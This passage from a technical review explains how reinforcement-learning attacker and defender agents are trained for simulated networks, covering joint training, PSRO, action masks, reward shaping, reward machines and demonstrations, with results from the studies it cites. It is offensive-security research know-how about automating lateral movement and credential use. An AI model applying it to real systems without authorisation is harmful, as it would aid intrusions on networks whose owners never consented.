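All of these success rates come from networks without a defender. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz et al., 2023) adds a learning defender that can reset a node, block a type of traffic or stop a service. Kunz and colleagues trained the agents for 300,000 steps on a network of 10 nodes.

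An attacker trained without a defender, using advantage actor-critic (A2C), scored about 321 in episodes of 2,000 steps. A2C is similar to PPO but does not limit how much the policy can change in one update. The attacker's score fell to 127 against a defender trained with a random attacker, and to 99 against a defender trained jointly with a learning attacker. But the defenders had an unrealistic advantage because they could see exactly which nodes the attacker had infected.

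Training the attacker and defender together at first produced a weak attacker. The episode ended whenever the defender failed to keep at least 60 per cent of the network available. This happened constantly early in training, so the attacker had to start again before getting far. By the time the defender had learned to keep the network running, the attacker was too far behind to recover. It scored 6 even on an undefended network, while an attacker that acted at random scored 61 in only 140 steps. When Kunz and colleagues removed the early endings and trained the agents again, the attacker scored 96 against the defender it had trained with.

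Even then, joint training did not clearly help the attacker. A PPO attacker that had never trained with a defender scored 138 against the same opponent, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The paper also lists two different scores for the jointly trained attacker on an undefended network, 309.7 and 117.9, so it is unclear whether joint training made the attacker weaker in general.

Some of the largest differences came from how the simulator scored impossible actions. When Kunz and colleagues deducted 1 point for each, an A2C attacker scored zero. It had learned to choose only actions that were always possible, and never tried to connect to another node. Without the deduction, the attacker scored 359.

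In *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (2023), Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues compared more learning algorithms in CyberBattleSim. Their network had 6 nodes and gave the attacker 1,542 actions, while the defender could only reset nodes. They trained each attacker jointly with a defender for 24 hours. Besides A2C, they tried evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to the neural network and favour those that improve its score. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, compares the current network with one altered version at a time. FB-ES does the same but updates the network more gradually, and the cross-entropy method (CEM) compares several altered versions at once. The strongest defender was trained with A2C and FB-ES in alternation. The attackers' average scores over 100 episodes were as follows:

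| Attacker | No defender | Random defender | Own training partner | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 467 | 382 | 422 | 255 |
| A2C and CEM | 452 | 353 | 295 | 255 |
| A2C and FB-ES | 444 | 386 | 250 | 250 |
| FB-ES | 396 | 362 | 275 | 244 |
| CEM | 374 | 340 | 254 | 194 |
| (1+1)-ES | 102 | 97 | 97 | 94 |
| Random actions | 38 | 33 | – | 33 |

A2C produced the best attacker, which averaged 349 points across all the defenders and the undefended network. But it scored more against its own training partner than against a defender that reset nodes at random. A defender may learn badly during joint training, so the attacker isn't guaranteed a strong opponent. The evolutionary strategies were more useful for defenders, especially when combined with A2C. Shashkov and colleagues trained only one agent per algorithm, so the small differences between the leading attackers may be due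 to chance.

In a simpler game with three nodes, the best attacker was trained with tree search and evolutionary updates. Tree search explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one, as the board-game program AlphaZero does. This attacker won 68 per cent of its games on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for A2C and 13 per cent for a random attacker. When both sides could also search ahead during the games, the differences nearly disappeared, possibly because the search mattered more than what the agents had learned.

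The 68 per cent average combines very different results against different opponents. The best attacker won all 300 games against the defenders trained with A2C or tree search, but only 30 out of 100 against the defender trained with CEM and 49 out of 100 against a defender that acted at random.

### Why does an attacker overfit to one opponent?

For an attacker in training, a defender whose policy never changes is effectively part of the network. Suppose the defender chooses action $d$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(d \mid s)$. The probability that the attacker's action $a$ leads to state $s'$ is then

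$$T_\mu(s,a,s') = \sum_d \mu(d \mid s)\, T(s,a,d,s')$$

where $T(s,a,d,s')$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ when the two sides choose $a$ and $d$. The attacker learns to maximise its return for this particular $T_\mu$. If a tactic works only because the defender has a blind spot, it still earns the full reward, and the attacker has no reason to learn an alternative.

For example, an attacker might have two routes to its target, with an 80 per cent chance of success on an unwatched route and a 20 per cent chance on a watched one. If the defender always watches route A, the attacker learns to always use route B and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Against a defender that watches route B, the same attacker succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. An attacker that picks a route at random succeeds 50 per cent of the time against either defender, so it is more robust but would score lower in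 a test against the original defender.

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) modified CAGE 4 so that the attackers could learn too. They used evolutionary algorithms instead of RL. Teams that evolved against a fixed opponent reached higher scores and held them for longer. When both sides evolved, their scores were less extreme and fluctuated more. They did not test the evolved teams against unfamiliar opponents, so the lower scores from joint evolution could reflect either weaker attackers or better defenders.

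The two-route example also suggests a reason for the fluctuations. If each side responds only to its opponent's latest policy, the attacker switches to route B, the defender starts watching B, and the attacker switches back to A. This cycle repeats without either side making lasting progress.

The clearest recent evidence of overfitting comes from defenders, which learn the same way attackers do. *Trident* (2026) tested existing defenders against an attacker built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker reduced their performance in CAGE 4 by an average of 628 per cent, which is possible because the scores are penalties with no lower limit. It also learned to avoid decoys. But Rice and colleagues' edits to the CAGE 4 script had a similar effect, so a large drop doesn't require a sophisticated attacker.

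### Training against a growing set of opponents

An attacker is less likely to depend on one defender's weaknesses if it trains against many. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) do this systematically, as Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, explain. The method starts with a few attacker and defender policies and repeats these steps:

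1. Run the simulator for every attacker–defender pair to estimate how well each side does.
2. Use the results to find an equilibrium, a mixture of policies for each side such that neither can gain by switching to another policy in the set.
3. Use RL to train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the set and start again, stopping when neither new policy does better than the existing mixture.

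Because old policies stay in the set, an attacker can't succeed just by countering the defender's latest policy. Lanier and colleagues measure the resulting strategies by their exploitability, the most that either side could gain by changing its strategy. In the two-route example, if the attacker always uses B and the defender always watches A, the defender could cut the attacker's success rate from 0.8 to 0.2 by switching, so the exploitability is 0.6. It is zero if both sides choose routes at random with equal probability.

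*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that double oracle, an earlier version of the method, reaches an equilibrium of the full game if each new policy is the best possible response. RL only approximates this response, so training may stop because the algorithm failed to find a better attack, even though one exists. This is more likely when there are many possible actions. In the simulator *CyGym* (2025), a single action can target any subset of the devices on the network, which makes ordinary RL difficult to use, so the simulator's designers added a search guided by the learned value estimates.

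The method also takes a lot of computation. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) used extra intermediate rewards to speed up the training of new policies. Lanier and colleagues focus on the computation needed to compare policies. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, there are 400 pairs to compare, which takes 40,000 simulated episodes at 100 per pair.

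The solution is to simulate only the defender-attacker pairs that matter most and predict the other results. If the equilibrium uses defender $i$ with probability $p_i$ and attacker $j$ with probability $q_j$, an error in the estimated result for that pair changes the defender's overall value by only $p_i q_j$ times the error. For a pair with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, an error of 1 point changes the value by 0.005. In one of the cyber simulators, simulating one pair chosen this way achieved as much as simulating four pairs otherwise did.

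PSRO produces attackers as well as defenders, but Lanier and colleagues mainly aim to find a defender that is hard to exploit. Low exploitability wouldn't show that the attackers can handle a defender or a network unlike those in training. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) provides a simulator better suited to testing this. Its attacker and defender learn by training against each other (self-play), and the simulator includes a tournament between trained agents and a separate set of evaluation scenarios.

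## How can a hand-written rule enter the learning process?

A designer can build a hand-written rule into training by changing the actions the agent may choose, the rewards it receives or the estimates it starts with. The same rule can speed up learning when applied in one of these ways and limit the finished policy when applied in another.

### A three-step attack

Suppose an agent has three steps to capture a server. It can attack the server directly with an exploit that succeeds with probability 0.2 per attempt. It can also use all three steps to go through a workstation. It first runs an exploit that captures the workstation with probability 0.8, then reads a stored credential, then uses that credential to connect to the server. The last two steps always succeed. The agent earns 1 point for capturing the server and nothing for anything else, with no discounting.

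The best policy tries the workstation first. If that exploit fails, two steps remain, which is too few for the credential route, so the agent uses them for direct exploits. At least one of the two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The overall chance of capturing the server is

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.872$$

An untrained agent that chooses at random among 40 actions at each step completes the credential route with probability (1/40)³ × 0.8, or once in 80,000 episodes. It captures the server by a direct exploit about once in 67 episodes, so nearly all its early rewards come from direct exploits. If it stops exploring too soon, it will attack the server directly three times, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

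A person could help this agent in at least six ways:

| Mechanism | What it changes | Does it still act after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | What the agent explores, and which policies are possible | Yes, unless the designer removes it |
| Override | What the agent explores and, if permanent, which policies are possible | Only if permanent |
| Reward shaping | The rewards | No |
| Starting values | Early exploration | No |
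| Reward machine | The rewards, and the policy's information about its progress | The stages do, but the rewards do not |
| Demonstrations | The rewards, or the policy at the start of training | No |

### Removing actions with a mask

An action mask is a function $m(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the agent may choose action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it may not. In PPO, the policy network gives each action a score $\ell(s,a)$, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With a mask, the formula becomes

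$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{\ell(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\, e^{\ell(s,a')}}$$

If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. Forbidding one raises the probability of each of the others to about 0.33. In practice, programmers replace the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). A DQN can also use a mask, by taking the highest value among the allowed actions.

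Huang and Ontañón proved that the usual training updates are still correct with a mask, even though the mask is not part of the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. The masked probabilities are therefore still a differentiable function of the network's weights, which is all the update rule requires.

The proof also shows why a network trained with a mask may never learn to avoid forbidden actions. The derivative of a constant is zero, so training never directly corrects the scores of those actions. Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple strategy game by training agents with a mask and then removing it. The agents scored 40 on all four map sizes with the mask, but without it they averaged 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, about 150 of the 200 actions allowed per game selected something that was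 not a valid unit.

An attacking agent trained with a mask may therefore need the same mask on a real network, so the mask must not depend on information available only in the simulator. A program can work out from the agent's own records which hosts the agent has discovered, but it cannot determine whether an exploit fits a host's software until the agent has scanned that host. In NASimJax, Simon and colleagues masked actions on undiscovered hosts and exploits that did not fit the host's software. They deliberately left in actions for which the agent lacked the privileges, because the agent can learn about those from its observations.

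These masks remove only actions that cannot work. A mask can also carry tactical advice, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, show for business problems such as inventory management. If a rule of thumb recommends action $h(s)$, their mask allows that action and others close to it:

$$m(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |h(s) - a| \le M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

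The threshold $M$ sets how far the agent may depart from the advice. This works for order quantities because ordering 101 items is close to ordering 100. Exploits have no such natural scale, so the designer of an attacking agent would have to list the allowed actions for each situation.

In the three-step attack, the mask's effect depends on how many actions it removes. If it leaves only the four useful ones (the workstation exploit, reading the credential, connecting, and the direct exploit), random play completes the credential route once in 80 episodes instead of once in 80,000. The mask still allows the best policy. Direct exploits still succeed more often at first, about once in 7 episodes, but the agent now completes both routes often enough to compare them.

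An expert rule is written with knowledge of attack practice and the simulator, while a naive rule merely seems sensible to someone without that knowledge. A strict expert mask might allow only the credential route. The agent would have almost nothing left to learn, but its chance of success could never exceed 0.80 because it could not fall back on direct exploits. A naive mask that only allowed direct attacks on the server would limit it to 0.488. Longer training can't overcome either limit. The strict expert mask could still be worth using if the agent would otherwise never discover the credential route, since 0.80 is much better than 0.488.

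Designers often have more than one mask. Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. The first allows only actions that both masks permit, which may leave no actions. The second gives one mask priority and uses the other only in states where the priority mask forbids nothing.

### Overriding the agent's choice

An override lets the agent choose an action and sometimes replaces it before it takes effect. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for DQN called rule-interposing learning and tried it on simple games. Each rule $r$ has a condition $\eta(r)$ and a set of recommended actions $\delta(r)$. At each step, the program finds the rules whose conditions are true and keeps only the actions that all of them recommend:

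$$\alpha(R,t) = \bigcap_{r \,:\, \eta(r) \text{ is true at } t} \delta(r)$$

If the agent's choice is not in this set, the program replaces it with a random action from the set, with probability

$$P_t = p_0 \, \beta^t$$

Here $p_0$ is the initial probability and $\beta$ controls how quickly it falls. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "acceleration rules", which fade, from "safety rules", which don't. Their acceleration rules used $p_0 = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, so the probability drops to about 11 per cent at $t = 10$ and 1 per cent at $t = 20$. For safety rules, $p_0$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the program replaces every action that breaks one. The paper is unclear about what $t$ counts. The explanation refers to rounds of training, but the pseudocode restarts $t$ in every episode, which would restore the acceleration rules' full influence each time.

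DQN can learn from the replacement action because Q-learning can use any recorded action, however it was chosen. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, so an override would require adjusting the update rule.

When several rules apply, the program favours the actions they all recommend, and if there are none, it ignores the whole rule set. Suppose an attacking agent has just captured a machine and holds an unused credential. One rule recommends using the credential or reading the machine's files, and another recommends reading the files or escalating privileges. The program favours reading the files, the only action they share. If a third rule recommends waiting because a defender has recently reset a machine, the three rules have no action in common, so the agent is free to take any action.

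Ignoring both rules when they conflict is reasonable for hints but not for safety rules. Zhang and colleagues' extended algorithm separates safety rules from acceleration rules and gives safety rules precedence. But if two safety rules conflict, neither restricts the agent at that step. A priority order like the one Stappert and colleagues use for masks would keep the more important rule in force.

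In the three-step attack, a fading override could teach the agent the credential route without permanently limiting it. The override would first steer the agent towards the workstation. As it faded, the agent could learn that direct exploits are the best use of the remaining steps after a failure, so it could still reach a success rate of 0.872. A permanent override that enforced the credential route would cap the rate at 0.80, as the strict mask does.

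Zhang and colleagues found that their networks had fully learned some of the rules by the end of training. The agent no longer needed those rules because it had learned from the recommended actions and their results. A permanent safety rule is more like a mask. One of their games penalises the agent for entering a trap, but an agent protected by the safety rule never enters one, so it never receives the penalty. Removing that rule after training could therefore be risky.

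### Bonuses that change the goal

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. The agent can still follow any policy, but the added rewards may change which policy earns the most.

Suppose the designer of the three-step attack adds a bonus of 0.4 for every scan to encourage the agent to gather information. Three scans earn 1.2 points, more than the server is worth. The better the agent learns, the more reliably it will scan three times and never attack.

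The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a well-known 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward again on each lap.

Giving the bonus only once prevents this kind of repetition, but it may still change the best policy. With a single bonus of 0.4 for the first scan, the agent should still try the workstation first. If that fails, a scan and one direct exploit yield 0.6 points on average, while two direct exploits yield 0.36. The agent therefore replaces one direct exploit with a scan, and its chance of capturing the server falls from 0.872 to 0.84.

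NASimJax's bonus for discovering hosts is limited in this way. The agent earns 1 point the first time it discovers each host and loses 1 point for every scan, so it gains nothing by repeating a scan. However, an agent that is ready to capture its last target can gain 2 points by first running a scan that reveals three more hosts. This incentive is weak because each sensitive host is worth 50 points.

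A penalty for impossible actions is also a form of reward shaping. Unlike a mask, it leaves those actions available, but it may also discourage useful ones, as it did for Kunz and colleagues' attacker.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can add rewards without changing the best policy if they follow a particular formula. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. When an action takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

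$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state usually earns the agent a bonus, and moving back takes away about the same amount. This added reward provably does not change which policies are best.

The simplest way to see why is to add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

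The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The sum does not depend on what the agent can observe, so the argument also covers attackers that see only part of a network.

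The proof in Klassen's slides works with individual actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value that Q-learning tries to estimate. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over possible next states. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma \Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, gives

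$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \big) \Big]$$

This is the same equation for a problem with reward $R + F$, so the optimal values in that problem are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ changes the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the gaps between the values do not change.

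Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change outside the formula, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make the best policy worse unless the designer knows something more about the problem. Such a change may still be harmless, but this isn't guaranteed.

The condition about the final state is easy to get wrong. Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the potential must be zero however the episode ends, including when the agent runs out of steps. Suppose the designer of the three-step attack gives the captured workstation a potential of 0.5, the stolen credential 0.8 and everything else zero. On the credential route, the agent receives 0.5, then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the server. The total is 1, the same as without shaping.

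Now suppose the designer forgets to set the potential to zero when time runs out. If the first exploit fails, the agent can attack the workstation again and, if that works, read the credential. It then has no time left to connect, but it keeps 0.8 points. With two steps left, the agent can now average up to 0.72 points if it starts with the workstation, but only up to 0.52 if it starts with a direct exploit. It therefore keeps attacking the workstation, and its chance of capturing the server falls from 0.872 to 0.80. Most attack simulators have a step limit, so designers could easily make this mistake in them.

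### Shaping and starting values

The theorem concerns the policy that is best in principle. It does not guarantee that training will find that policy, or find it quickly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does to the learning itself, by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table of values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the extra rewards. The other receives no extra rewards but starts with

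$$Q_0'(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections to their tables. Their values for every action in a state $s$ always differ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. If the agents choose actions based only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, as in the usual methods of exploration, they behave identically.

A designer can therefore write advice directly into the starting table. In the three-step attack, suppose actions in states where the agent has captured the workstation start with a value of 0.5, and all other actions start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first successful workstation exploit raises its own value from 0 to 0.05, although the agent has received no reward. This makes the agent more likely to repeat the exploit before it has ever reached the server. Without the advice, the exploit's value would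 rise only after the server's reward had spread backwards over several successful episodes.

Starting values can also slow learning down. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high starting values, it grows only polynomially, at least when actions have predictable results. This is because an action that turns out worse than its starting value loses value, which leaves untried actions with higher values.

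Müller and Kudenko showed how sensitive reward shaping is to an agent's initial estimates, using a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance, yet agents whose initial estimates were all −1 or all 1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took longer to settle, and starting at 0.01 fixed that. With this potential, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earns less. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action because each one earns less than it estimated. If it starts at −1, it may settle for a poor action that did better than expected.

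To correct such a mismatch, they shift the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}$$

This adds $b$ to the reward for every step except the last, because the final potential must remain zero. The shift may therefore make ending an episode look much better or worse than it is. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable for short episodes or tasks where the agent must reach a particular end state, and many simulated attacks have both features.

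Discounting can also penalize progress. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an action that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The best policy is still the same, but the signal is misleading early in training, when the agent needs it most.

Once the agent has enough experience, the starting values should no longer matter. Stappert and colleagues note that Q-learning with a table is theoretically guaranteed to reach the best policy, but deep RL is not. A neural network also has no table to fill in, so its starting values are awkward to set. Shaping is often a more practical way to give a deep RL agent the same advice.

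### Dividing an attack into stages

A rule about the order of an attack, such as "connect to a new machine after finding a credential", depends on what has already happened, so applying it requires memory. A reward machine provides this memory with a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress and sets the reward for each stage.

Li, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, applied the idea to lateral movement. They define a reward machine as

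$$\mathcal{R} = \langle \mathcal{P}, L, U, u_0, \delta^u, \delta^r \rangle$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is a set of events, such as "discovered new credentials" or "privilege elevated". $L$ is a program that detects these events from the agent's last action and the observations before and after it. $U$ is the set of stages, and $u_0$ is the first one. The function $\delta^u$ determines the next stage from the current stage and the detected events, and $\delta^r$ determines the reward.

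Their first machine has four stages:

1. Find new credentials.
2. Use them to connect to a new machine. If they run out without a successful connection, return to stage 1.
3. Escalate privileges on the new machine. If this succeeds but the goal is still ahead, return to stage 2 if there are unused credentials, and otherwise to stage 1.
4. Stop, because the agent has reached the goal.

The agent earns 1 point for escalating its privileges and 10 for reaching the goal. The second machine has the same rewards but adds a first stage, in which the agent looks for new machines before it looks for credentials.

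The agent learns a separate Q-function, $Q_u$, for each stage $u$ except the last, where no further rewards are possible. After action $a$ takes it from observation $o$ to $o'$ and from stage $u$ to $u'$, the update is

$$Q_u(o,a) \leftarrow Q_u(o,a) + \alpha \Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(o',a') - Q_u(o,a) \Big)$$

If the action completes a stage, the highest value comes from the next stage's Q-function. An action in stage 1 can therefore gain value from what it makes possible in stage 2. Li and colleagues use a neural network for each Q-function.

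An agent can also reuse each experience for all the stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, it has not completed the task, but it has still learned the way there. The algorithm calculates what the reward and next stage would have been if the robot had been in each of the other stages, then updates all the Q-functions. With a table of values, this method still converges to the best policy for the machine's rewards if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

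The qualification "for the machine's rewards" matters because those rewards define the task. If a reward machine for the three-step attack rewarded capturing the server only after the workstation and credential stages, direct exploits would earn no reward. The strategy with the best success rate, which uses the intended route as a fallback, would then no longer be worth learning, and the agent could count on only the 0.80 from the credential route. The designer could fix this by adding a transition that moves to the final stage and gives the full reward whenever the agent captures the server.

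Li and colleagues' reward machines also give a reward for every privilege escalation that follows the prescribed order, so an agent may gain by capturing ordinary computers before it finishes the task. This suits their aim of taking over as many computers as possible, but it would distract the agent if only the final target mattered.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a hierarchical version that learns one policy for completing each stage and another for choosing the next stage. It often learns quickly, but it may learn a worse overall policy because each stage's policy is trained only to finish that stage as soon as possible. The robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another would make the whole trip shorter. An attacker could likewise steal the easiest credential even if a different one led more directly to the target.

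They also describe a way to keep the original task and use the machine only for guidance. The method calculates a potential for each stage from the machine's own rewards, then adds potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

After training, the agent no longer needs the rewards, but it must still identify its current stage to select the right Q-function. The event detector therefore must work on any network where the agent operates. Li and colleagues' detector uses only the agent's actions and observations, so it needs no hidden information from the simulator. If it wrongly reported a successful connection, though, the agent would switch to a policy for the wrong stage.

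### Learning from demonstrations

Some knowledge is easier to demonstrate than to write down. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. A small mistake can take the policy to a state missing from the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. After cloning, the policy can continue learning by RL.

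Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *GAIL-PT*, use demonstrations to set the reward instead. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's choices from the demonstrator's. If $D(s,a)$ is its estimate that a choice came from the agent, the two networks compete over

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big]$$

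where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's. The discriminator tries to make this quantity large by telling the two apart. The agent tries to make it small by acting like the demonstrator. The discriminator's output replaces the simulator's reward during training, but the finished policy can act without it.

The paper's "expert knowledge" came from previously trained agents. Chen and colleagues considered it too difficult and expensive to collect rules from security experts, so they saved the actions of agents whose attacks had succeeded. A small NASim network with eight hosts and 72 actions had only one best path, and they repeated it to make the data set larger. The agent was therefore learning from a known solution to that network, which is much more specific help than a general rule about attacks.

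Selecting only successful attacks also makes it harder for an agent to learn what to do after a failure. In the three-step attack, successful recordings of the credential route never include a failed workstation exploit, so an agent that copies them has no example of the fallback. If the demonstrator followed the best policy, about 8 per cent of its successful attacks would include the fallback, because direct exploits account for 0.072 of its 0.872 chance of success. A small set of recordings could easily include none of these attacks.

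## How much do expert rules help?

Expert knowledge usually helps attacking agents learn faster. There is less evidence that it improves their final policy, although rewarding each stage of the attack produced a very large improvement in one 2026 experiment. Many comparisons stop training too early to measure the final policy, or change several things at once.

### Learning faster and ending up better

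Suppose a plain agent's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 80 per cent over 1,000 episodes and then stays there. A guided agent starts at 20 per cent and reaches 80 per cent after 200 episodes. The guidance has saved 800 episodes, but the final policies are equally good. If the experiment stopped after 200 episodes, the guided agent would be at 80 per cent and the plain agent at 16 per cent, and readers could easily conclude that guidance produces better attackers.

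Horta, dos Santos and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Enhancing Red Team Agent Learning with the Kill Chain Catalyst Algorithm*, measure these effects separately. The offset is the agent's performance in the first episodes. The speed is its average improvement per episode until performance settles:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{|c_{\text{settled}} - c_{\text{initial}}|}{e_{\text{settled}} - e_{\text{initial}}}$$

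Here $c$ is the quantity being measured, such as the success rate, and $e$ is the episode number. In the example, the plain agent improves by 0.08 percentage points per episode and the guided agent by 0.3. Horta and colleagues' third measure is the average once performance settles. They call this "generalization", but they measure it on the server the agent trained on, so it is the final performance.

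In *Ask the Expert* (October 2026), a large language model acts as the expert and guides a defending agent's training. The table shows the guided defender's lead over plain PPO, in points, in CAGE 2 and its predecessor, CAGE 1.

| Challenge and attacker | Early lead | Lead at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 36.2 (after 50,000 steps) | 3.6 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 8.9 (after 100,000 steps) | 18.0 |
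| CAGE 2, B-line | 28.4 (after 100,000 steps) | 3.6 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 41.1 (after 100,000 steps) | 1.8 |

Plain PPO later made up most of the early lead in three of the four cases, but in the fourth the lead doubled.

The same study also tested potential-based shaping. Against B-line in CAGE 1, the best shaped defender finished at −34.4, worse than plain PPO at −25.9. Shaping that is harmless in theory can therefore still worsen an agent's performance when training time is limited.

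### Prior knowledge in capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag contest, hackers break into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) built simple simulations of such tasks and trained agents on them with tabular Q-learning. Agents usually lost 1 point per action and gained 100 for finding the flag.

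In the easiest task, one of a server's 64 ports was vulnerable, and the vulnerable port changed from episode to episode. The best strategy is to scan the server and then exploit the port the scan identifies. Over 100 repetitions, agents without prior knowledge needed about 200 episodes to learn this, although a person could write it as a one-line rule.

A harder task had $N = 4$ ports, $V = 5$ possible services and $M = 4$ possible input parameters, one of which the agent might need for its exploit. Zennaro and Erdődi estimated the number of states as

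$$|\mathcal{S}| \approx 2^{11} N^3 V M$$

which is about 2.6 million. They used a technique called lazy loading, which adds an entry to the Q-table only when the agent first encounters that situation. After a million episodes, the table had about 350,000 entries. This relies on the assumption that most combinations never occur, and it gives the agent no advice on how to attack.

For a website task, Zennaro and Erdődi used stronger prior knowledge and had the agent learn one policy for all the files on the site, because people interact with different files in much the same way. The agent encountered only about 180 states, and after 100,000 episodes it could find the flag in 8 to 10 actions. However, an agent cannot learn to treat two situations differently if the designer has declared them equivalent. Zennaro and Erdődi did not report results without this simplification or without lazy loading,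 so it is unclear how much training either one saved.

Demonstrations sped up learning on the server task. Three agents trained on 100, 200 or 500 examples of successful attacks by a hypothetical human expert, then on 100 episodes of ordinary training. An agent without demonstrations needed almost 2,000 episodes to match the agent with 100, and all 100,000 of its episodes to match the agent with 500. If each demonstration counts as an episode, the agent with 100 demonstrations learned about 10 times as fast as the agent without any, and the agent with 500 learned about 170 times as fast.

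This is strong evidence of faster learning, but it doesn't show that the final policy was better. All the agents' rewards were still far from optimal, and the guided agents stopped training after 100 episodes of their own. Zennaro and Erdődi also warn that demonstrations make an agent less likely to discover strategies substantially different from human ones. The journal version, *Modelling penetration testing with reinforcement learning using capture-the-flag challenges* (2023), argues that designers need to restrict exploration anyway, because the problem's complexity grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

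### Demonstrations from trained agents

Chen and colleagues took their demonstrations from agents that had already learned to attack, and tested the demonstrations in NASim and on a real machine. In NASim, they compared Q-learning with and without 5,000 recorded choices, training each agent for 20,000 episodes. On a network of 8 hosts, agents with the demonstrations found the best path after 3,000 episodes instead of 4,000. They needed 3,500 instead of 5,000 when one of those hosts was a decoy, and 2,000 instead of 3,000 on a network of 23 hosts.

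The final attacks on the small network took 9 steps with or without demonstrations. On the larger network, the agent trained with demonstrations needed 15 steps and the one trained without them needed 17 or 18. Demonstrations sped up learning on both networks and slightly improved the final policy on the larger one, but the paper does not report how many times the NASim agents were trained.

These savings also leave out the episodes needed to produce the demonstrations, since an agent first had to find a successful attack for the next agent to copy. If that takes 4,000 episodes and the guided agent needs another 3,000, the total is 7,000, compared with 4,000 for training one plain agent. The method reduces total training only if the demonstrations are reused, for example on similar networks.

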